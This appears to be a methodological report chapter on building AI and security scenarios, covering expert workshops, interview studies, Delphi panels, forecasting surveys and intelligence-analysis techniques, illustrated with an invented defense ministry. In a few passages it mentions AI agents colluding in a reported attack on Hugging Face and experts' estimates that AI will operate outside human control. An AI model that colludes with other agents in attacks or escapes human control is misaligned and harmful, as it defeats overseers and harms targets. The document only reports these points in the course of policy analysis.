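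Participants split into breakout groups, and each group discussed one scenario with a facilitator. The notes cover seven discussions because the hosts divided Hypercompetition into one version where companies are in control and one where states are, and Hyperpower into an American and a Chinese version. If all seven groups met at once, each had about four members, few enough that one talkative person could dominate the notes.

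The groups still added their own ideas. The one discussing Precarious Precipice warned of "autonomous agent collusion" sixteen months before hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face. It also worried that people would forget how to do work that machines had taken over.

Many hosts then hold a vote, as the British Government Office for Science did with its shortlist of 13, though Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not mention one. Who is invited can decide the result. Suppose the invented ministry asks 20 people whether to write a scenario in which a supplier withdraws its service. Half of the officials, a quarter of the suppliers' representatives and three-quarters of the operators (the staff who would use the systems) want it.

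| Guests | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 officials, 8 suppliers, 4 operators | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | Rejected, 9 to 11 |
| 8 officials, 4 suppliers, 8 operators | 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 | Accepted, 11 to 9 |

Nobody changed their mind between the two rows. The ministry only replaced four suppliers with four operators.

Finally, the hosts decide which remarks become findings as they draft a report, then ask for comments. Cass-Beggs and da Mota invited participants to review a draft, but the final text does not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

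Above all, they recommend that governments start preparing for a full range of futures, including one in which a company or state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also call for limits on AI that could help attackers cause mass harm, wider use of reliable AI, arms control between the leading AI powers, and safeguards against one faction taking control of the most powerful systems. Their most ambitious proposal is to stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

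Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, from "necessary bets", which address a particular scenario. They argue that governments may have to begin both now, because the bets might otherwise not be ready in time. Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 does not address security or military matters, according to Policy Forum Politique's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, so the workshop apparently had little effect on it.

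The call to prepare for AGI and superintelligence is also the workshop's "overarching finding". But before the workshop began, three of the five scenarios already featured superintelligence by 2030, so the finding partly repeats the background paper.

### Two groups of experts

In an interview, no colleagues can interrupt or intimidate the expert, but the interviewer chooses both the expert and the questions. Two studies show how much these choices affect the result.

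For their eight scenarios about AGI and world power, Pavel and colleagues looked for prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI. They warn that most of their interviewees were AI experts, so the scenarios may emphasize technical factors over others. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026), a study by four OpenAI employees, drew mainly on senior national security leaders. They thank 18 people for speaking with them, all at American institutions, including a former deputy secretary of defense, two former deputy national security advisers and two retired generals.

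| | Pavel and colleagues | Pruet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who they interviewed | 26 people, mostly AI experts | 18 people, mostly current or former national security officials |
| What the interviewees raised | How many developers will have AGI; competition with China; weak international governance; job losses; loss of human control | Whether armed forces can adopt AI; less time for decisions; a lower political cost of going to war; use by authoritarian governments |
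| What readers can check | The questions, but not the names | The names, but not the questions |

The security leaders talked about institutions they had tried to change. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". None expressed confidence that they could predict AI's future.

The AI experts focused less on technical issues than the warning suggests. They mostly discussed governments, companies and relations between states, possibly because of the interview questions. Pavel and colleagues showed them draft futures, sorted by whether governance "wins" or "loses", and asked which was most likely. They then asked what would happen if private companies led development or if the US government took it over. Almost anyone answering those questions would discuss governance and centralization. One of the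 drafts, The Corked Bottle, kept its name in the final set.

The OpenAI study may reflect its interviewees in another way. Five of the 18 work or have worked in the American nuclear weapons program or its laboratories, and the study's opening example is about nuclear deterrence. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up undersea sensing research tenfold by 2030. The United States might then face a century's worth of advances in a decade, before the last of its planned missile submarines was first deployed. Either the interviewees or the researchers may have come up with this example.

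The two studies asked about different things at different times, so differences in who took part can't explain every difference in the results. The participant pools are also connected, since Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, was one of OpenAI's interviewees. That makes any agreement between the studies less impressive.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the OpenAI interviews. It surveyed a larger group of 111 practitioners and experts, 87 percent of whom had served in the US government. Like the OpenAI interviewees, they saw people and institutions as the main obstacle to military use of AI. But national security experts evidently do worry about loss of control, at least when asked about it. The median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the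 middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. The survey closed on July 15, just before the break-in at Hugging Face became public.

More than 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they don't represent officials in general. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but can't correct for who was invited or chose to answer, although the foreword presents the sample size as a protection against bias.

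CIGI's own workshops also show how much the results depend on a workshop's purpose and participants. In 2021 and 2022, CIGI ran workshops initiated by Canada's defense research agency, with participants from the defense department, the armed forces, other parts of government and research institutions. They examined data sharing, teamwork between people and machines, and the ethics of autonomous systems. These workshops took place before ChatGPT was released, which probably explains some of the difference from Rogue ASI.

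### How a group changes its members' judgments

A background paper can anchor a discussion by pulling participants' later judgments toward the first figure or idea they see. In a 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed real estate agents the same house, gave them the same information except for the asking price, and asked them to value it. Agents who saw a price of $83,900 valued the house about $7,400 higher, on average, than those who saw $65,900. The agents generally denied relying on the asking price. A scenario date such as 2030 could similarly affect experts discussing when superintelligence might arrive.

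A shared paper may also draw discussion away from what only one person knows. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his advantages among the members, so that no one member could see that he was best, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him, although they could have identified him by pooling their facts. In a workshop, everyone can discuss the background paper, but an engineer's knowledge of one unreliable data center may never come up.

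The Ottawa notes are consistent with anchoring but don't prove it. The AI Stall group's "central insight" was that adoption would transform security even if the technology stopped improving, and the same point appears in the published scenario. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted that scenario from the background paper after the workshop, so the group may have influenced the published version.

Rank affects whether a group accepts a correct answer. In the 1950s, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave reasoning problems to American bomber crews made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. On one problem, crews nearly always accepted the right answer if the pilot had it, but only about six times in ten if the gunner did. The effect was weaker in crews that Torrance had put together for the experiment. Rank is therefore a bigger concern when a ministry invites a director and her own staff than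 when a host gathers strangers. The Chatham House Rule is little help because it only keeps outsiders from learning who said what, and a junior analyst's boss may be in the room.

Security clearances limit who can take part, so a ministry that holds a secret-level workshop loses most outside AI researchers, especially foreign citizens. If the workshop is open, officials must withhold some of what they know. In their instructions for a workshop on AI in nuclear command, the organizers warned participants that classification had limited the scenario descriptions and asked them not to "fight the scenario" (Institute for Security and Technology, *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities*, 2025). This request saves time, but it discourages participants who think the premise is wrong from saying so.

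People also tend to favor futures in which their work matters. Pruet and colleagues conclude that governments need better information from AI laboratories, which suits OpenAI. CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative exists to promote international governance, and its scenarios mostly call for international cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey of 111 practitioners and also funded the meetings behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). This doesn't show that anyone was insincere, since people often choose a job or cause because they already believe it is important. A host who invites specialists will therefore get their beliefs as well as their knowledge.

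### Who is usually missing

| Group | Why hosts seldom include it | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens of rival states | Security rules, visas and possible trouble at home | How their government might interpret a policy |
| Smaller countries | Travel costs, and hosts who invite people they already know | Futures in which neither leading power takes their interests into account |
| Operators | Managers can't spare them, and hosts want senior guests | Where a system fails in daily use |
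| Labor | Few contacts between unions and security agencies | What would make workers accept or resist automation |
| Skeptics of AGI | The invitation assumes AGI, so they decline or never receive one | Detailed accounts of slow progress and failed adoption |

A Chinese participant might have changed the Ottawa discussions of Hyperpower. The group that imagined an American superintelligence debated whether it could solve the world's problems, but also feared nuclear war and a military coup. The group that imagined a Chinese one identified no benefits, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Several participants regarded the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the risk. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some answered that Canada should hope to be on good terms with Washington. A Chinese scholar might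 have led them to examine their assumption about American values, even without persuading anyone that Beijing was trustworthy.

In the notes, labor appears mainly as a source of trouble. Participants expected job losses to cause unrest and feared that AI would make unhappy people more dangerous. They recommended income support, but a union representative might have asked who would decide which jobs to automate. Pavel and colleagues asked their interviewees whether AGI was likely in the near term, but skeptics who said no still had to answer a series of questions that assumed it.

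### Remedies and their costs

The ministry could run separate panels for officials, suppliers and operators, and compare their lists. This keeps directors from silencing operators, but it takes more staff time and gives whoever merges the lists a lot of influence. Separate panels also lose some of the benefit of mixing people. Several participants in Ottawa said they had never before seen such different specialists discuss these subjects together. One said that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks".

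Perry World House and RAND commissioned separate papers from specialists in AI, international relations and national security rather than a joint draft. This keeps the specialists' disagreements visible, but readers have to work out how the arguments fit together.

Publishing the attendance list lets readers look for missing groups and conflicts of interest. But intelligence officers may then stay away, and others may say only what their employers would approve. Publishing only a count of participants by profession and employer is a reasonable compromise. Hosts should also publish the background paper and the questions, since these can influence the result as much as the participants do.

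Bringing in the missing groups mostly costs money. The ministry would have to pay for travel and for someone to cover an operator's shift, and perhaps hold an unclassified session for foreign guests. One representative of each group is not enough, because a single union official among 20 security specialists will probably either defer to them or have to speak for every worker in the country.

Two other remedies, anonymous answers and a person assigned to disagree, have their own methods. As the simplest precaution, the ministry can ask each guest, before sending the background paper, to write down the five drivers that matter most to the decision. This adds about a week, and some of the lists will be poor, but the team will have a record of what people thought before they read the paper or heard from the director.

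## Delphi panels

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions in several rounds without learning who gave which answer. Between rounds, the organizers show them a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and each expert can revise their own answers. A defense ministry could use such a panel to keep a director's rank from affecting how the group treats a junior analyst's answer.

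### How the rounds work

One axis of the ministry's matrix depends on how soon a frontier system can run a year-long engineering project without supervision. The team asks ten experts for the year by which they think such a system has a 50 percent chance of existing.

The experts answer separately, usually on a questionnaire, and give their reasons. The organizers remove the names, put the answers in order, and find the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark the ends of the middle half. They send everyone these figures and a selection of the reasons with the next questionnaire. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half had to defend or reconsider it.

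The organizers also need a stopping rule. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, stop when the experts agree closely enough, or stop when the answers no longer change much. A scenario team should probably wait for stable answers rather than for agreement, because a panel can split into two lasting camps. If the rule required agreement, the organizers would have to keep sending out the questionnaire until enough experts gave in.

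### From bombs to personality drugs

The mathematician Olaf Helmer (the Helmer-Hirschberg of the 1967 paper) and his colleague Norman Dalkey tried the method at RAND in a study dated 1951. They asked seven panelists how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the panelists as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end the range was 167 to 360, so the highest answer had gone from a hundred times the lowest to just over twice, though nobody has been able to test the estimates.

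The study stayed secret for about ten years. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the method was meant to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts.

For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those 82, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14 or 15 people returned each one.

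The science panel began by listing inventions that the world needed and could achieve within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer merged the suggestions into 49 items and asked the panel how likely each was to be achieved in various periods. They found reasonable agreement on ten items, then chose 17 of the other 39 at their own discretion for further rounds. The table follows two of the 17, with the year by which the panel thought each had an even chance of being achieved.

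| Questionnaire | Control of hereditary defects: median (middle half) | Drugs that change personality: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The range narrowed for both items, but the median for the drugs also moved 67 years. The panel's membership had changed, and the wording had changed from "personality control drugs" to something much more specific. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the experts had persuaded one another. They guessed that the clearer wording had helped narrow the ranges, and were even less sure why the medians had moved.

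Events can also change a panel's answers. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the war panel estimated the probability of another major war. Among the members who answered both times, nobody raised their ten-year estimate, and the median cut was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer attributed the lower estimates to world events during those seven months.

Intelligence analysts adopted the method within a few years. The CIA, for example, used it in *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* (1971). Japan has run Delphi surveys of future technology at regular intervals since 1971, and Daye (2018) counts the 2009 survey as the ninth.

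### Learning or conformity

In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that panelists' opinions usually converged, mostly between the first and second rounds. On questions whose answers he could check, their opinions also became more accurate.

Panelists' estimates can converge without anyone learning anything, though. Suppose nine panelists think the ministry could replace a failed supplier in three months, but an operator who has done it says nine months. The range narrows if the others learn from her account and move toward nine months. It also narrows if she sees the median and moves to three, but then the panel loses its only informed answer. Anonymity protects her from pressure by her director but not from pressure to match the median. Helmer's procedure also made holding out slightly more work, because only panelists whose answers fell outside the middle half had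 to defend them.

In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) thought Delphi typically produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also criticized its vague questions and snap judgments on complex issues, and cited considerable evidence that expert and lay opinions were often indistinguishable. He concluded that Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that institutions should stop using it until experiments supported it.

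He acknowledged that his critique covered about 150 of several hundred studies and did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. That comparison matters to the ministry because it will consult experts whether or not it uses Delphi. Gordon and Helmer had already argued that most objections to Delphi apply even more strongly to less systematic uses of intuition.

Later experiments mostly support Delphi panels. In RAND's own tests in 1967 and 1968, anonymous feedback worked slightly better than meeting face to face. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the literature in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than a simple pooling of separate answers in 12 of 16 studies. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over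 other structured group methods. Many of the experiments also used students and questions with known answers, so the results may not apply to experts guessing about 2050.

One plausible explanation for the gains is that well-informed panelists keep their estimates while others move toward them. The ministry could check for this by recording which panelists change their estimates and asking them why. It could also share only the panelists' reasons after the first round and withhold the median until later.

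Sackman's doubts about expertise have some recent support. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. It found that subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters are not typical laymen, but the result is a reason to include some good forecasters on a panel of specialists.

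Sackman did allow that Delphi might be valuable as an informal way to stimulate thinking. This exception matters a lot for scenario teams, because they often need the experts' reasons more than their numerical estimates.

### A year that nobody chose

Suppose that after the last round, five of the ministry's ten panelists say 2028 and five say 2050. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the two in the middle, so it is (2028 + 2050) ÷ 2 = 2039, which is 11 years away from every panelist's answer.

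The summary could lead to a bad decision. Since 2039 is later than 2032, the team would classify the forecast as slow progress. Relying on suppliers works well in both of the ministry's slow scenarios but fails in both fast ones, and half the panel expects fast progress.

The median is also unstable when opinion is divided like this. Adding an eleventh panelist could move it by 11 years, to 2028 if the newcomer says 2028 or to 2050 if the newcomer says 2050.

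Quartiles only partly solve this problem. Here they are 2028 and 2050, which shows that the panelists disagree but not that none of them chose a year in between. Sackman raised this problem when he asked whether publishing only the middle half of the answers was misleading. Likewise, in the survey of 111 security practitioners described earlier, the middle half of the answers on loss of control ran from 15 to 75 percent, which could reflect a single broad spread of opinion or two camps.

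If the team reports clusters instead, it publishes the number of people at each date along with their reasons. Before publishing, it should check that both camps are answering the same question. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* argues that a forecast is useful if it helps separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. If one camp thinks "without supervision" allows a weekly check by an engineer and the other doesn't, better wording may remove most of the disagreement.

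If the gap remains, the team can build a scenario from each camp's reasons. The panelists who say 2028 may expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI. In their scenario, this happens in 2027, and AI reaches the threshold a year later, while the ministry's new data center is still under construction. The others may believe that long projects require a kind of reliability that nobody yet knows how to produce. In their scenario, AI gets cheaper and more useful every year but still needs close checking, and the ministry replaces its machines several times before 2050. The team can then ask both camps what they expect to see by the end of 2027 and use the differences as signposts.

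The five-to-five split partly reflects whom the ministry invited, and with only ten panelists it may be due to chance, so it does not mean that each scenario has a 50 percent probability.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. About once a month, it surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. This is a forecasting survey rather than a classic Delphi panel, because participants don't revise their answers to each question over several rounds of feedback. They do explain their answers, and experts wrote more than 460,000 words of reasons in the first three surveys.

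The institute also asks experts for probabilities, so it can distinguish disagreement between them from each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in the forecasts to each source. A scenario team needs this distinction so that it doesn't mistake ten people who each consider any year from 2028 to 2050 possible for two opposing camps.

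The panel's best-known date is 2050, the median expert's forecast for AGI, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

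The date also depends on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. If it does arrive, the median expert put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier, 50 percent on 2050 or earlier, and 75 percent on 2065 or earlier. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent, with a middle year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives the chance of AGI by each date without assuming that it arrives:

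- By 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20 percent
- By 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 percent
- By 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

These results are rough because multiplying two medians does not necessarily give the median of the combined answers. But they suggest that the experts gave AGI a better than even chance of arriving by some date after 2050, but not by 2050.

Strictly speaking, the experts were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticized how the institute reported another question about what panelists would say, and the institute changed its wording. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting competitions and works with superforecasters, had a similar complaint about a survey published in February. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary left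 out nuances that were in the full report.

The Forecasting Research Institute has found that the median expert was too cautious about recent AI progress. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. One reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest. Some forecasters were also bolder than the median expert, including a quarter of the superforecasters, who had expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

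Similarly, the median expert in the 2026 survey predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Neither case proves that 2050 is too late a forecast for AGI, since a system can do well on benchmarks and still be unable to do a whole job. But both give the ministry a reason to read the explanations of the panelists who predicted the earliest dates.

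The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions are probably more useful to scenario writers than its forecast of when AGI will arrive. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A team can put each figure into the matching scenario, while a single forecast of, say, $58 billion would fit neither.

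In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models. For a defense ministry outside the United States that relies on American suppliers, losing a model it already uses could be worse than never getting it, so it should ask its own panel about restrictions on access as well as on release.

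## Structured techniques in intelligence analysis

Intelligence analysts work alone or in small teams more often than in large expert groups like Delphi panels, and they can hold a judgment for years without anyone asking what it is based on. Structured analytic techniques are set procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. Some also produce scenarios or parts of scenarios.

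### After September 11 and Iraq

Analysts in the United States long treated these techniques as optional. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) traces the change to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which many people blamed partly on intelligence failures. Before the invasion, many analysts assumed that Iraq still had the kinds of weapons it had once built, and took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

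The agencies then wrote manuals. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns against questions that already contain their answer, and its example is "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" It is a companion to the better-known CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, which sorts techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments easier to see, contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques look for new perspectives and alternative futures. These six are the most useful for building scenarios:

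| Technique | Family | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Diagnostic | Lists what must be true for a judgment to hold |
| Indicators | Diagnostic | Lists events to watch for under each hypothesis or scenario |
| High-impact/low-probability analysis | Contrarian | Works out how an unlikely but serious event could happen |
| "What if" analysis | Contrarian | Assumes that an event has happened and explains how |
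| Outside-in thinking | Imaginative | Starts from broad forces outside the analyst's usual subject |
| Alternative futures analysis | Imaginative | Builds several futures, usually with a two-axis matrix |

### "The leading state will keep its lead"

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Teaming Handbook*, a US Army text, gives four steps for a key assumptions check. Analysts write down their current judgment, list every premise behind it, including unstated ones, and ask why each must be true. They then keep only the premises essential to the judgment and consider what might make those false. The handbook allows an hour or two for this.

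Suppose the invented ministry's analysts believe that the United States will keep its lead in frontier AI through 2032. They might produce this list:

| Assumption | Why they believe it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power will keep producing better models | It has done so for years | A method that needs far fewer chips |
| Export controls will keep Chinese developers short of chips | China's own chip output is still small | Smuggling, or a change of policy in Washington |
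| Chinese developers can't copy American models quickly | American models were still ahead in May 2026 | Theft or distillation |
| American developers will keep working at full speed | They compete hard with one another | Another serious accident |
| Whoever has the best model leads | Most reports measure the lead this way | China adopting AI faster |

The last assumption is a choice about what "lead" means, so the analysts should rewrite their judgment to say that the most capable system will be American. They need the other four assumptions, some more than others. One of the handbook's questions is whether an assumption could have been true in the past but less so now. That question applies to the fourth assumption because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. A two-week pause shortens a lead of several months only slightly, but a six-month halt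 by American developers alone could end it.

Analysts also ask whether a supposed assumption is really an uncertainty. The speed of copying probably is, and Sullivan and Feldman made it one of their three axes. A key assumptions check can therefore give a scenario team axes that brainstorming would miss, because people rarely think to list something they have always taken for granted as uncertain. However, the check can't show that the analysts have chosen the wrong judgment to examine. For example, the United States could keep its lead until 2032 and still refuse to share its best systems with the ministry.

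### Unlikely events and what to watch for

High-impact/low-probability analysis suits an event that officials have never thought through because they consider it unlikely. Suppose every American supplier withdraws its service from foreign governments within one week in 2030. Following the handbook, the analysts define this event precisely, then devise one or more paths to it. On one path, a spy steals a model through an allied government's network and Washington orders the suppliers to cut off foreign customers. On another, an accident leads the suppliers to end any service they can't monitor closely. The analysts add possible triggers, list signs that each path is beginning, and look for things that could prevent the withdrawal, such as an agreement that lets American inspectors into the ministry's data center.

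A "what if" analysis assumes that the suppliers have already left, and the analysts work backward to specify what must have happened at each stage. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND review of intelligence papers, describes a paper that came from such an exercise among several agencies. The paper covered the event's possible causes, timing, actors, targets and methods, but did not estimate how likely the event was. Leaving out the likelihood spares a team an argument about whether the event is worth discussing, but a minister then can't tell how much to spend on preventing it.

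In outside-in thinking, analysts first list the social, technological, economic, environmental and political forces that could affect their subject but that nobody involved can control. They then add the factors that someone can influence, and check for evidence that each one matters. A specialist in American export policy might ask, for instance, what suppliers would do if insurers stopped covering accidents at foreign sites.

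Alternative futures analysis usually follows the matrix method that the ministry has already used, but analysts sometimes adapt it. One paper in the RAND review kept the two axes and replaced the four corner stories with three, each based on a specific action a foreign government might take. It then showed a range of ways a second government might respond. This design seems well suited to questions about AI, where the response to a breakthrough is often harder to guess than the breakthrough itself.

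Analysts use indicators, called signposts in earlier sections, to connect all of these techniques to events. The handbook tells analysts to write a separate list of indicators for each scenario, review the lists regularly, and judge which scenario is most likely by how many of its indicators have changed. It adds that a list can make a disagreement within a team less personal if both sides agree in advance on what would count as evidence.

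Counting indicators is the weak part of this procedure. Suppose four indicators for Priority Customers have appeared and only two for Buyer's Market. If three of the four, including new data centers in Texas, would be just as likely in either future, the team has one useful observation for the first scenario and two for the second. Artner and colleagues also point out that indicators come from historical precedents, which may not warn of a break with the past.

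### Assumptions that a plan depends on

RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around 1990. It resembles a key assumptions check, but planners apply it to a plan instead of a judgment about the world. They first look for load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force a major change in the plan. They then identify which of these could plausibly fail within the plan's lifetime and choose signposts that would show an assumption starting to fail.

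The ministry could apply this technique to its option of relying on suppliers. That plan assumes that prices will stay affordable. The ministry would still pay if prices doubled, so this assumption isn't load-bearing. The plan also assumes that Washington will keep access open. This assumption is load-bearing because the plan fails without access. It is also vulnerable, since the ministry's forecasters gave a 15 percent chance of a restriction before the end of 2032. A possible signpost is a new contract clause that lets suppliers suspend foreign customers at Washington's request.

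Analysts using the method then plan two kinds of action. Shaping actions make the failure less likely, for example by negotiating a guarantee of access. Hedging actions prepare for the failure in case it still happens. The ministry needs 36 months to build its own facility, so if a signpost gave six months' notice, the ministry would be without service for 30 months. If buying a site and reserving an electricity connection now cut the building time to 18 months, the gap would shrink to 12 months. The ministry would still need some reserve machines for those 12 months, which is an argument for building on a small scale.

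The main limit of this method, which Pavel and colleagues drew on for their AGI scenarios, is that planners can test only the assumptions they identify. They may miss the most dangerous assumption because they all share it.

### How often analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues looked for structured techniques in three small samples of finished intelligence papers.

| Sample | Papers | Papers using a technique |
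|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 63 papers, 18 (29 percent) used at least one structured technique, about a decade after Congress required such techniques. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since almost all of those described their research design.

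Papers that used structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than papers that did not, which tended to predict a single outcome in which current trends continued. But a paper that contains alternative scenarios covers more outcomes almost by definition. The reviewers also relied on their own judgments of quality and did not check whether any prediction came true. They found excellent papers that used no structured technique. They presented the review as a pilot and warned against applying its results to intelligence papers in general.

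In his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency. One in three said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who had received training were more likely to use them. Those who thought the techniques valuable were also more likely to use them, but the difference was smaller. Time pressure made no significant difference, which is surprising because almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. Analysts may find it easier to cite lack of time than lack of interest, though a survey of 80 people could also miss a modest effect. If Coulthart is right, a ministry that wants its analysts to check their assumptions should fund training before it extends their deadlines.

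### Whether the techniques improve judgment

Coulthart also reviewed a random sample drawn from more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three techniques: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the analysis of competing hypotheses. A later review by Coulthart was similarly favorable about the analysis of competing hypotheses, but Mandel and colleagues consider that verdict unwarranted. They object that the existing studies were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

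To use the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and scores each cell from -2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst adds up only the negative scores and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Suppose one hypothesis scores +2 on four pieces of evidence and -2 on a fifth, while another scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and -1. The analyst favors the second hypothesis, whose negative total is -1 rather than -2, although almost no evidence supports it.

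Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigned to two equal groups. One group had just been trained in the technique and had to use it, while the other could use any method. All the analysts read about a detained man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes, and estimated the probability that he belonged to each. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. This information was enough to calculate the correct probabilities, which were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

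| | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100) | 177 | 154 |
| Correlation between an analyst's ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. The gap in accuracy between the groups was small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. Oddly, as the last row shows, analysts who used the technique were much better at recognizing which clues mattered but didn't use that knowledge to make better estimates.

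Simple arithmetic improved the estimates more. If an analyst gives probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120, and subtracting 5 from each brings it to 100. Corrections of this kind cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Some of that gain is mechanical, since averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much. But averaging also ranked the tribes more accurately, which it couldn't do for random numbers.

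The participants had worked as analysts for only 14 months on average, and the exercise gave them all the hypotheses and had a known answer. A scenario team's main difficulty is thinking of the hypotheses. The results are good evidence against relying on this technique for probabilities, but weak evidence about "what if" analysis or outside-in thinking, which aren't used to make estimates.

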